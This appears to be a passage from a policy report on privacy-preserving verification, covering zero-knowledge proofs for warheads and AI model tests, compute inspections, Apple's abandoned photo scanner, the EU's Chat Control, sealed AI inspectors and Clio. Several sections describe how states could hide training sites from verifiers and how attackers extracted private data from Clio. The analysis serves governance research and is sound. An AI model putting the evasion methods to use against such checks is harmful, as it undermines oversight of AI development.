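The reference warhead poses a harder problem. The protocol shows that the items match one another, but Marleau and colleagues note that they could all match an empty container. Someone has to establish by other means that the reference is a real warhead, and then guard it between inspections.

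*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes software that lets a state commit to records of its warheads and use zero-knowledge proofs to show treaty compliance without disclosing sensitive operational details. The researchers built a prototype and ran it in simulation.

### Proving that an agency followed its own rule

Governments could also use these proofs to show that they treat their own citizens properly. A tax agency keeps its rule for choosing whom to audit secret so that people can't arrange their accounts to avoid an audit. But the secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether it audits the government's critics more often. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll proposed a remedy in his 2015 thesis, *Accountable Algorithms*, and developed it with other computer scientists and lawyers in a 2017 article of the same name.

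The remedy relies on commitments, which are short strings of characters that, like a sealed envelope, hide their contents and prevent the sender from changing them later. Suppose the agency's secret rule is to audit anyone whose deductions exceed 40 per cent of income. The agency publishes a commitment to this rule before it looks at any tax returns. For each taxpayer, it then publishes commitments to the data it used and the decision it reached, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produces that decision from that data. A woman with deductions of 30 per cent can confirm that the agency used her correct figures and the same rule as for everyone else, without learning the 40 per cent threshold.

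If the agency chooses some people at random, it also has to prove that it didn't pick the random numbers to suit itself. One way is to combine its numbers with numbers from an outside party.

The proof shows that the agency applied its rule consistently, but not that the rule is fair. A court or legislative committee therefore has to read the rule and approve the sealed version before the agency uses it. The proof also does not keep the rule secret from taxpayers who compare their results, since enough audited and unaudited people could work out the 40 per cent.

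Kroll's scheme is still a proposal, although a rule this simple would need little computing. The scheme could also strengthen the encrypted message classifier described earlier. Once an independent inspector had approved the word weights, the agency could prove to every user that the encrypted weights on their phone were the approved ones.

### Proofs about AI models

Governments may one day limit how companies train or use powerful AI models, for instance by requiring safety tests before release. Companies would then have to prove things about models they keep secret, and an AI model involves far more arithmetic than a tax rule.

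*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a developer to prove that a model achieved a certain score on a test. The auditor first decides what to measure and what counts as a pass. The developer then commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test material only after this commitment, so the developer can't tune the model to it. Finally, the developer runs the test and proves that the committed weights produced the score. The warhead inspector's late choice of detectors serves a similar purpose to the auditor's late choice of test material.

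To build such a proof, the developer's computer must turn the model's calculation into an enormous set of equations and show that it holds numbers that satisfy them all. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys the resources this requires. The figures below, from that survey and from Liang and colleagues, come from different hardware and security settings, so only large differences between them are meaningful. A token is a word or part of a word.

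| What the proof covers | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| One step of fine-tuning a small add-on to a language model | 3–13 billion weights | 2–4 minutes |
| One pass through a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes |
| A test on 512 tokens, main operations only | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |
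| Writing text | 31 billion weights | 0.02 seconds per token |

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, so the developer does nearly all the work. Proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, the computers that trained a model in three months would need 250 years to prove that the training was done as described. Nobody has proved the full training of a large language model in this way.

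Proving what a finished model does takes much less computation. The last figure in the table comes from the company Attestable, whose system proves 53 tokens a second on a single AI chip, faster than most people read. A company could therefore already prove that an answer came from an approved model.

Liang and colleagues keep the computation needed for their proof manageable by leaving out training, so a developer who had used ten times the permitted computing could still pass their test. They also timed only the main operations, not a complete run of the protocol.

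### Inspecting the chips

Full cryptographic proofs currently take too much computation to be used for checking how a company trained a model. Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed an early alternative in 2023 in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and re-run short stretches of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched the record. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly amass thousands of them. Re-running 1 per cent of a training run adds only about 1 per cent to the computation, but it has to be done on computers that both sides trust with the secret weights.

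*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. A verifier must establish that declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that declared data centres did no other work, and that no undeclared data centres exist.

Inspectors could check for undeclared work at a declared site by measuring the power its chips use and comparing it with the declared jobs. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the chips appear from their power use to have been busy throughout, but the declared jobs account for only 6.5 million chip-hours, the owner has to explain the other 700,000, which is equivalent to almost 1,000 chips running all month.

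Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources of evidence of compliance. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These need no new technology, but they depend on people noticing violations and being willing to report them. The technical methods could protect secrets better, but many don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that a state could evade them until researchers solve a long list of problems. British officials have tested evaluating AI models confidentially in secure enclaves, but current enclaves are probably hackable.

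The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. This leaves ordinary computer users alone, which Baker and colleagues see as a possible protection against government overreach. But once trained, a dangerous model may not need thousands of chips to run.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The verification methods it covers include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and challenge inspections, in which inspectors ask to visit a place they find suspicious.

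Governments have not got that far. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Such a channel lets the two governments talk about an accident but not inspect each other. In November their presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI. Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. The same month, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on what the two countries could verify.

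### Sites that nobody declared

A proof covers only what somebody presents for checking. An inspector who has confirmed ten warheads still doesn't know whether an eleventh is hidden in a tunnel. Glaser and Goldston's slides list hidden warheads as a very important problem, "but not discussed here". Similarly, a laboratory could prove that it had followed every safety rule while its owner ran a second laboratory in a garage.

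Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose whichever part of the system is least likely to catch them. Once checks at declared sites are good enough, improving them further does little to stop a state that can build an undeclared site.

For AI, the difficulty depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared sites by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, they contain:

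| H100 chips | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or water chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A small site can still exceed a strict cap on training. If each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, the lowest cap in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed. As training methods improve, the same number of chips will also produce more capable models.

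These estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state might keep a secret site off the electricity grid by powering it with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers.

The sea is a less promising place to hide a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a site with 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Satellites would probably miss its heat except in calm, shallow water. But a large training run needs constant repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips, it had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. Building the site would also require some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, whose movements are easy to track, and shipyards that can make pressure vessels.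 Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

### Combining declarations, inspections and sensors

If every large site must be declared, an undeclared one is already a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what it was used for. Satellite images can reveal possible undeclared sites, and challenge inspections can then settle the doubtful cases.

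Random inspection makes it risky to move equipment from a declared site to a secret one. Suppose a state has registered 100,000 chips and moved 1,000 of them. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one that is missing, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. But inspecting registered chips can't detect chips that nobody registered.

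To close that gap, governments would have to track chips from the factory. This is feasible for new chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips and only three companies make the specialized memory they need. Existing chips are harder to track. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Nuclear and biological materials have no comparable serial numbers, and a pathogen can multiply after an inspector has counted the samples.

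Searching for smaller sites subjects more innocent people to scrutiny. A site with 100 H100s uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, and the United States has millions of such businesses. AI chips tend to draw steady power day and night, so inspectors could search electricity records for that pattern. Secure computation could help by revealing only the steady users that are not on the list of declared sites. But refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power, so inspectors would have to rule them out one by one.

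Whistleblowers and informants could narrow the search, since even a well-hidden site needs staff. Some proposals go further and call for governments to monitor where AI researchers work. That would be much cheaper than inspecting millions of buildings, but it would mean watching people again instead of equipment.

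## Scanning everyone's devices for forbidden content

Client-side scanning checks content on a person's own device before encryption or upload. Like the redesigned freedom tag, it examines private material on a device that people carry everywhere and sends out only an alarm. The largest public dispute over the technique concerned images of child sexual abuse, not weapons.

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find child sexual abuse images among the photos its American customers stored in iCloud, its online storage service. It never launched the system. The European Union has been debating a proposed law since 2022 that, in its original form, would have extended scanning to encrypted messages.

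### How Apple's system would have worked

Other companies already searched for known abuse images on their own servers, where they could read customers' files. Apple wanted to find the same images without learning anything about customers' other photos. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review by Apple (2021) describe the steps:

1. The phone converts each photo that is about to go to iCloud into a short number, or fingerprint, using a method called NeuralHash. Slightly cropping or resizing a photo, or turning it black and white, leaves its fingerprint unchanged.
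2. The phone compares the fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, which Apple has scrambled so that the phone's owner cannot read it. The comparison is a private set intersection, and the phone does not find out the result.
3. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which contains the fingerprint and a low-resolution copy of the photo. The voucher has two layers of encryption, and Apple can remove the outer one only if the photo matches the list.
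4. Under the outer layer is one share of the key to the inner layer. Apple needs shares from about 30 matching photos to reconstruct the key.
5. Apple's servers check the low-resolution copies with a second fingerprinting method, and then an employee looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports.

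The threshold in step 4 is easiest to understand when it is two shares. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the left edge of a graph, at position 0, and each share is a point on that line. A single point, say a height of 7 at position 1, fits lines that cross the edge at any height. Only one line also passes through a second point, a height of 9 at position 2, and it crosses the edge at 5, so the key is 5. A threshold of 30 uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine. The phone also mixes in dummy vouchers so that Apple cannot count a customer's matches while they are below the threshold.

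Apple could not make the list itself, because American law does not allow it to hold the images. It planned to take fingerprints from child-safety organizations and keep only those supplied by at least two organizations under different governments. Every customer in the world would receive the same list as part of the operating system, and outside auditors could check that Apple had added nothing. Customers who didn't want their photos scanned could turn off iCloud Photos.

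### Error rates and outside reviews

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and found three false matches. It found none in a separate set of about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. To be cautious, it assumed an error rate of one in a million, about thirty times the rate it had measured. It then chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

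The threshold accounts for most of this accuracy. Suppose a billion people each store 10,000 photos, and each photo independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match:

| Matches needed to flag an account | Accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 million |
| 2 | About 50,000 |
| 3 | About 165 |
| 30 | Effectively none |

In practice, errors are not fully independent. Thirty nearly identical holiday photos might all match by the same mistake. A reviewer would probably notice the error, but only by looking at the photos. With this threshold, Apple would also miss people with only a few known images.

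Apple published assessments by three outside researchers. In *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, Benny Pinkas (2021), a cryptographer who pioneered research on private set intersection, checked the security proofs and found "an excellent balance between privacy and utility". Bellare (2021), in *The Apple PSI Protocol*, reported a second proof by different methods, which covered the key sizes Apple would use. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, the computer-vision researcher David Forsyth (2021) wrote that he knew of no approach that preserved privacy better. He also noted that the system would miss a moderate share of individual images but was nearly certain to detect anyone trying to store many such images.

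As with other secure computation, the proofs cover the calculation but not the accuracy of NeuralHash or the contents of the list.

### The objections in *Bugs in our Pockets*

NCMEC called the plan "a game changer", but an open letter against it gathered more than 7,500 signatures, according to The Markup. Civil-rights groups warned in a separate letter, published by the ACLU (2021), that governments would use the system for censorship. More than 90 organizations joined that letter, according to EFF, a digital-rights group.

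The most detailed criticism came two months later in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). One of the fourteen authors, Ronald Rivest, also helped design SecureDNA, so not all of them opposed private screening in general. They praised Apple for publishing its design and using some of the best people in the field, but concluded that the system was still not trustworthy. Their main objections would apply even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

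One risk is that a government could demand that Apple add pictures of a protest or a banned religious leader to the list. Users could not tell, because nobody may publish the images behind it. Apple replied that it would refuse, and that its reviewers would see that such pictures did not show abuse. This is a good defence against a secret addition, because the culprit would have to corrupt two child-safety organizations as well as Apple's reviewers. It is much weaker against a law that orders Apple to change the list, the threshold and the reviewers' instructions together.

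Apple had given in to governments before. It had moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Abelson and colleagues also ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus, which count as two jurisdictions, submitted a list together. China had already used a scanner with a hidden purpose. In 2009 it required Green Dam on every new PC. The authorities advertised the program as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them.

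Another objection is that the scanner would search people whom nobody suspects. Abelson and colleagues call client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed" and argue that the law should treat it as wiretapping. They think it would be more compatible with human rights for police to install a scanner on one suspect's phone under a court order. They also distinguish between what people share with a company and what they keep on their own devices. Apple's software would have examined only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but a small change would let it search everything else on the phone. Monteiro (2026) argues in *Security Is Not Enough* that objections to Apple's system depend on an idea of privacy that goes beyond security.

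Abelson and colleagues also worry that scanning would make searches too cheap, because expense limits how many people a government can search. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. At that price, tapping a billion Apple devices would cost more than the world economy produced that year. Wiretaps are not directly comparable, since officers may have to listen for weeks. But once every phone has a scanner, searching all of them for one more picture costs almost nothing.

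The system also had technical weaknesses that could let people avoid detection or cause false alarms.

### Compared with scanning on servers

The main reply to these objections is that companies were already searching people's photos in a less private way. Pinkas points out that to scan photos on its servers at scale, a company needs copies it can read.

| | Scanning on a company's servers | Apple's design |
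|---|---|---|
| Where software reads the photos | On the servers | On the customer's phone |
| What the scan lets the company see | Any uploaded photo | Low-resolution copies of matching photos, once an account passes the threshold |
| Photos that the customer never uploads | Out of reach | Left alone, unless someone changes the software |

Apple's design does better on the first two rows, but its critics were mostly worried about the third. The comparison also depends on what a company would otherwise do. Apple's design exposes less than a search of readable photos on a server, but more than end-to-end encryption without scanning, which lets only the photos' owner, or the people in a conversation, read the content.

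Apple delayed the system in September 2021 and cancelled it in December 2022, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). Gizmodo quotes Apple as saying that "children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". The Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, complained that Apple had abandoned a plan that showed privacy and child safety could coexist.

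Apple (2023) answered that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves. It said that searching for one kind of content could create demand for searches of other kinds, including in encrypted messages, and that a tool built for one government might lead others to ask for their own. Apple also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political or religious activity. Two years earlier, it had said that the published list fingerprint, the audits and the human reviewers would provide that assurance.

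Apple's last reason was that parents on other platforms had got into trouble over innocent pictures of their babies. This concern applies less well to Apple's own design. Software that classifies new images can easily flag innocent ones by mistake, but NeuralHash only looked for copies of known images.

Apple instead expanded a feature that detects nudity in pictures a child sends or receives. The phone shows the child a warning, and Apple does not receive the picture. This avoids most of the objections to Apple's scanner, but a warning would not stop an owner who intends to do harm.

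### The European Union's Chat Control

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a child sexual abuse regulation widely known as Chat Control. The proposal covered end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a briefing by the anoni.net community. A provider cannot read such messages on its servers, so in practice it would have to scan them on users' phones.

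The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to the law. In 2023 the Parliament said authorities should be able to order scanning only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a court's approval. The Council dropped compulsory scanning of all private messages from its position in November 2025, according to reports collected in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Critics objected that the new text would still push companies to scan "voluntarily". By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law.

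The remaining dispute is about who should face scanning. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, explains that the Council wants to let companies scan all their users if they choose, while the Parliament wants to make them scan suspects. A German diplomatic cable from November 2026, summarized in *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), records the positions in more detail:

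| | Whom companies may scan | What they may look for |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Particular users, with approval in advance | Known images |
| At least nine governments | Any user | Known images, new images and grooming |
| Several other governments | Any user | Known images, in some cases also new ones |

Grooming means contacting a child online in order to abuse them.

Temporary rules already allow companies to scan unencrypted messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). In March 2026, the Parliament voted by a margin of one to reject automated assessment of unknown material. In June, governments moved to revive the temporary rules (Euronews, *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime*, 2026). A new version followed in July, which lasts until April 2028 and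 exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

Negotiators met on 29 September but could not agree on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), the Council's presidency had no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders. The campaigner Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that the talks are due to finish on 8 December 2026 and that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against scanning everyone.

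Encryption may also be disputed again. On 1 December a leaked document showed that Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, had proposed deleting the voluntary rules' explicit protection for encrypted messages. Reuter reports a warning from the German Bar Association that this could allow companies to use client-side scanning. The Council's position no longer includes compulsory scanning of everyone, but voluntary scanning on people's phones remains possible. If the talks fail, the temporary rules remain in force.

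Supporters of scanning argue that the current rules leave children unprotected. The Internet Watch Foundation, which maintains a list of known abuse images, says matching known images works and protects privacy. According to the German cable, the Commission's representative argued that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching on a large scale. Spain's representative said a Spanish group had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

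There is little official evidence on how well existing scanning works. Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States in 2020, but Abelson and colleagues complained that there were no proper statistics on what happened to such reports. The Commission has evaluated voluntary scanning in Europe, but a representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil-liberties group, says the evaluation does not clearly show whether scanning on this scale is proportionate. Apple's three errors in 100 million photos do not show how well scanning works in general, because other companies use different software, and recognizing new images or grooming is much harder than matching known pictures.

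### From abuse images to weapons

Apple's reviewers mostly examined what the system would reveal if everyone used it as intended, and found that it would reveal very little. Critics mostly asked who could change the system, and whether anyone should search a private phone without suspicion. Of the five parts of structured transparency, the design had strong input and output privacy but weak flow governance, because Apple alone could change the software and governments could pressure Apple.

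As a result, several large companies still scan readable messages on their servers, with renewed legal permission in Europe, while Apple's method, which exposes less, never launched. A government that proposed a similar scanner for weapons-related content should expect the same objections, however good its cryptography. But many people might accept more intrusion to prevent millions of deaths. The episode doesn't rule that out, because Apple announced a finished plan without asking its customers, and thousands of signatures don't measure public opinion.

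A scanner for weapons would also be harder to build. Possessing the images Apple was looking for is itself a crime, so a correct match is strong evidence against the owner, but a match with a paper on dangerous viruses, like a correct alarm from SecureDNA, would reveal little about the person's intentions. Apple could wait for 30 matches because some offenders keep large collections, but an attacker may need only one document. With a threshold of one match, the calculation above produced about ten million wrongly flagged accounts.

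A list of known files would also miss an attacker who writes a new plan. The EU's governments face a similar problem with new images and grooming, so many of them want software that can judge unfamiliar content. Simple methods don't do this well enough. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of about 5,000 words, many of them slang for drugs and guns, that Europol, the EU's police agency, used to search text. Used on everyone's phones, the list would presumably flag many hunters, gun collectors and novelists. To tell them apart from someone planning an attack, the software would have to understand what they had written.

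## AI systems that read everything and report little

A language model can often tell a novelist from someone planning an attack, because it interprets a whole message instead of counting suspicious words. Such a model could be the sealed inspector sketched in *Security without Dystopia*, which follows any clue but sends out only a threat report that need not reveal the clues behind it.

The DNA screeners and Apple's photo scanner can find only what is on a list, and the Bandits protocol can answer only a question that somebody wrote in advance. An AI system that reads everything could consider together facts that mean little separately. A large purchase of fertilizer is ordinary for a farmer, but more worrying if the buyer has no land and has just written a farewell letter.

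It could also match things described in different words. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, imagine two banks with confidential lists of suspicious accounts. One list includes a customer who keeps making deposits just under $10,000, and the other includes an account whose deposits are split to stay below a threshold. A private set intersection would find no match, but a language model can identify both as the same trick. The same ability might let it recognise an unlisted weapon if someone's notes made clear what the device was for.

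### The parts of the seal

A secure enclave encrypts the memory a program uses, so that the computer's owner and its other software cannot read it. People elsewhere still need to know which program is inside. They can find out by remote attestation, which works like this:

1. The outsider sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key held in the hardware.
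3. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program.

The random number stops the operator from replaying an old answer. Changing one character of the program changes its fingerprint. A model's weights are also a file, so the fingerprint can cover them too, and then nobody can secretly retrain the model. But developers would have to update the model as weapons and language changed, and someone would have to inspect every new version.

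The next part is a limit on what the system can report. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among sixteen threat codes carries four. A paragraph of free text can include a name, an address and a medical history. The tightest limit protects privacy best, but it gives investigators little information. If they receive only "yes" and a case number, they have to investigate the person's life to find out why, and most of the privacy is lost. If the report includes an explanation, the explanation may expose an innocent person before anyone has checked it.

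The last part is to erase the system's working memory after each case, so that it can't build up a file on anyone. But this makes clues harder to follow, because a plot may take months and its early steps may look harmless. To connect those steps, the system must either keep notes on people or reread stored records, and either would be data worth stealing.

### Trusting a model instead of a proof

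The fullest argument for such a system is *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind. It proposes that a capable model could act as the trusted third party that cryptographers have spent decades trying to do without. In the simplest example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer. They agree on a model, a prompt, and rules that the inputs must be whole numbers and the output must be either "first" or "second". Each enters a figure, and the model outputs the answer and stores nothing.

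Secure computation already solves that problem well. The proposal is more useful for questions that nobody can write as a formula. In another of its examples, a landlord wants to know whether a business tenant has damaged the property. A model reviews the day's camera recordings using a prompt both sides have approved, and it can output only "YES" or "NO", so the landlord never sees the tenant at work. This is the freedom tag's task on a small scale, except that the tenant has agreed to the question.

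Cryptography can't yet handle such tasks at a practical speed. Duddu and He report that cryptographic methods for running generative models take hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds each, a report of 300 tokens would take almost 17 hours. An enclave runs the model on ordinary unencrypted numbers behind a hardware barrier, which is far faster, but users have to trust more things:

| | Secure computation | A sealed AI model |
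|---|---|---|
| What hides the data during the calculation | Mathematics, and key-holders who do not collude | The chip, its manufacturer and the surrounding software |
| What hides the data in the answer | The agreed formula, which fixes exactly what comes out | Output rules, and the model's own discretion if it writes text |
| Why the answer should be correct | The protocol computes the agreed formula | The model did well in tests |
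| What people can ask | Questions they can state precisely | Almost anything they can put into words |

Shumailov and colleagues call their guarantees "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography. They think part of the weakness is unavoidable, because a request in ordinary language has no exact mathematical meaning, so an answer to it cannot be proved right. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a puzzle that does have an exact answer, checking whether a network was correctly coloured with three colours. The model was right 35 per cent of the time and recognised 14 per cent of the correct colourings. It is long out of date and a current model should do much better, but even an excellent test score would not prove that the next answer will be right.

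Hardware enclaves can also leak information through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the leading AI chips in early 2025 had no built-in way to ensure that no data remained from earlier jobs, so a careful operator had to switch them off and on between jobs.

Full attestation also works best if the model and its software are public, since a fingerprint is of little use to someone who can't inspect the program it identifies. But attackers can study a public model in private, much as they can study a public list of DNA hazards.

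Duddu and He describe their system as the first implementation of the idea. They found that an enclave alone was not enough, because the model could still repeat private details in its answers. So they trained the model to resist doing this and added a second component that checks each answer and rewords anything sensitive. In their tests, very little private information leaked, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. They assume the chip's manufacturer is honest and don't analyze side channels. They tested the system on tasks such as answering questions about a document, so their results don't show how well a sealed model would find a terrorist.

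### Private AI services and misuse

Sealed AI is already a consumer product, though companies built it to prevent themselves from seeing users' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, handles requests too demanding for a phone. Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp in 2025, and Google announced one for its own AI features later that year. All three companies say their staff cannot read what customers send. Apple publishes its server software so that researchers can inspect it, and an iPhone will send a request only to a server that attests to running a published version.

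An operator that can't read requests can't have staff review the suspicious ones. It can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or block them with a filter that runs inside the sealed system. Apple's design also separates each request from the customer's identity, so a filter that detected a bomb plot could block the request but could not reveal who sent it.

A government that wanted Drexler's inspector could order a company to add an alarm to such a server. If the server's software is published, outside researchers would have a good chance of noticing the alarm, which would make a secret order harder to carry out. A law could still openly require the alarm.

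### Clio and the study of AI conversations

Most large chatbot services can read their customers' conversations, but there are far too many for staff to review. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out how people were using its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read their chats. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, one model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few users. Another model describes each remaining group, and analysts see only the descriptions that pass a final check for private information.

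Anthropic tested this on 5,000 conversations, using another model to look for details that could identify a person or a small group. It found such details in about 10 per cent of the original conversations, about 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The checking model was right 98 per cent of the time on a separate set of examples. These results are good, but they are experimental and don't guarantee privacy. Tamkin and colleagues say that a formal guarantee such as differential privacy is hard to apply to written descriptions.

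Clio also provides some evidence that a general-purpose system can notice what narrower tools miss. It found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also showed that the company's simpler misuse detectors had been wrongly flagging people who wanted help with a résumé or were working out combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters.

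Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. Anthropic could have processed more than 240 million conversations for the price of one average American wiretap, so cost would do little to limit this kind of searching, just as it does little to limit phone scanning.

Clio's privacy protections depend on why staff are using it. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees researching general usage have no access to raw conversations and never examine any one person's behaviour. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. This makes sense because staff can't ban an account they can't identify, but it means the same software can protect or remove users' anonymity, depending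 on its settings.

Even in that mode, Clio is a poor model for catching a lone attacker. It looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it to answer their own questions in 2026. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only grouped results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results and failed.

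In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report a more successful attack under different conditions. Working on a local copy of Clio, they recovered private medical facts from up to 65 per cent of the artificial patient chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack on its live system possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most practical today.

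### The account that OpenAI flagged in Canada

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, searches conversations for signs of violence, and its staff can read them. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems, including AI models that reason about what they read, flag worrying conversations, which trained employees then review in context. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation or ban the user. The company tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

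In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but OpenAI did not contact the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people there. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 more were injured. Some employees had raised the alarm months earlier, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

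OpenAI's vice-president of global policy gave the company's explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. After the attack, the company discovered that the killer had also used a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

The software had therefore done the hardest part of its job eight months in advance, by picking one account out of hundreds of millions. The failure was in deciding what to do next. A sealed inspector told to report only imminent and credible plans would also have reported nothing if it had read the chats as the staff did. A referral might not have prevented the killings either, since the police would have had to decide how to respond to someone who had not described a definite plan.

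O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria in the months before the letter. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behaviour specialists now help with difficult cases. The company would have referred the account under the new rules. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. The minister said that OpenAI would recheck old cases under the new standard, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson did not confirm this.

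OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to police between July and September 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Without knowing how many of the people referred were dangerous, outsiders can't tell whether the looser rule is preventing attacks or mostly sending police to the homes of people who were angry or writing fiction. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), which could help if it includes outcomes.

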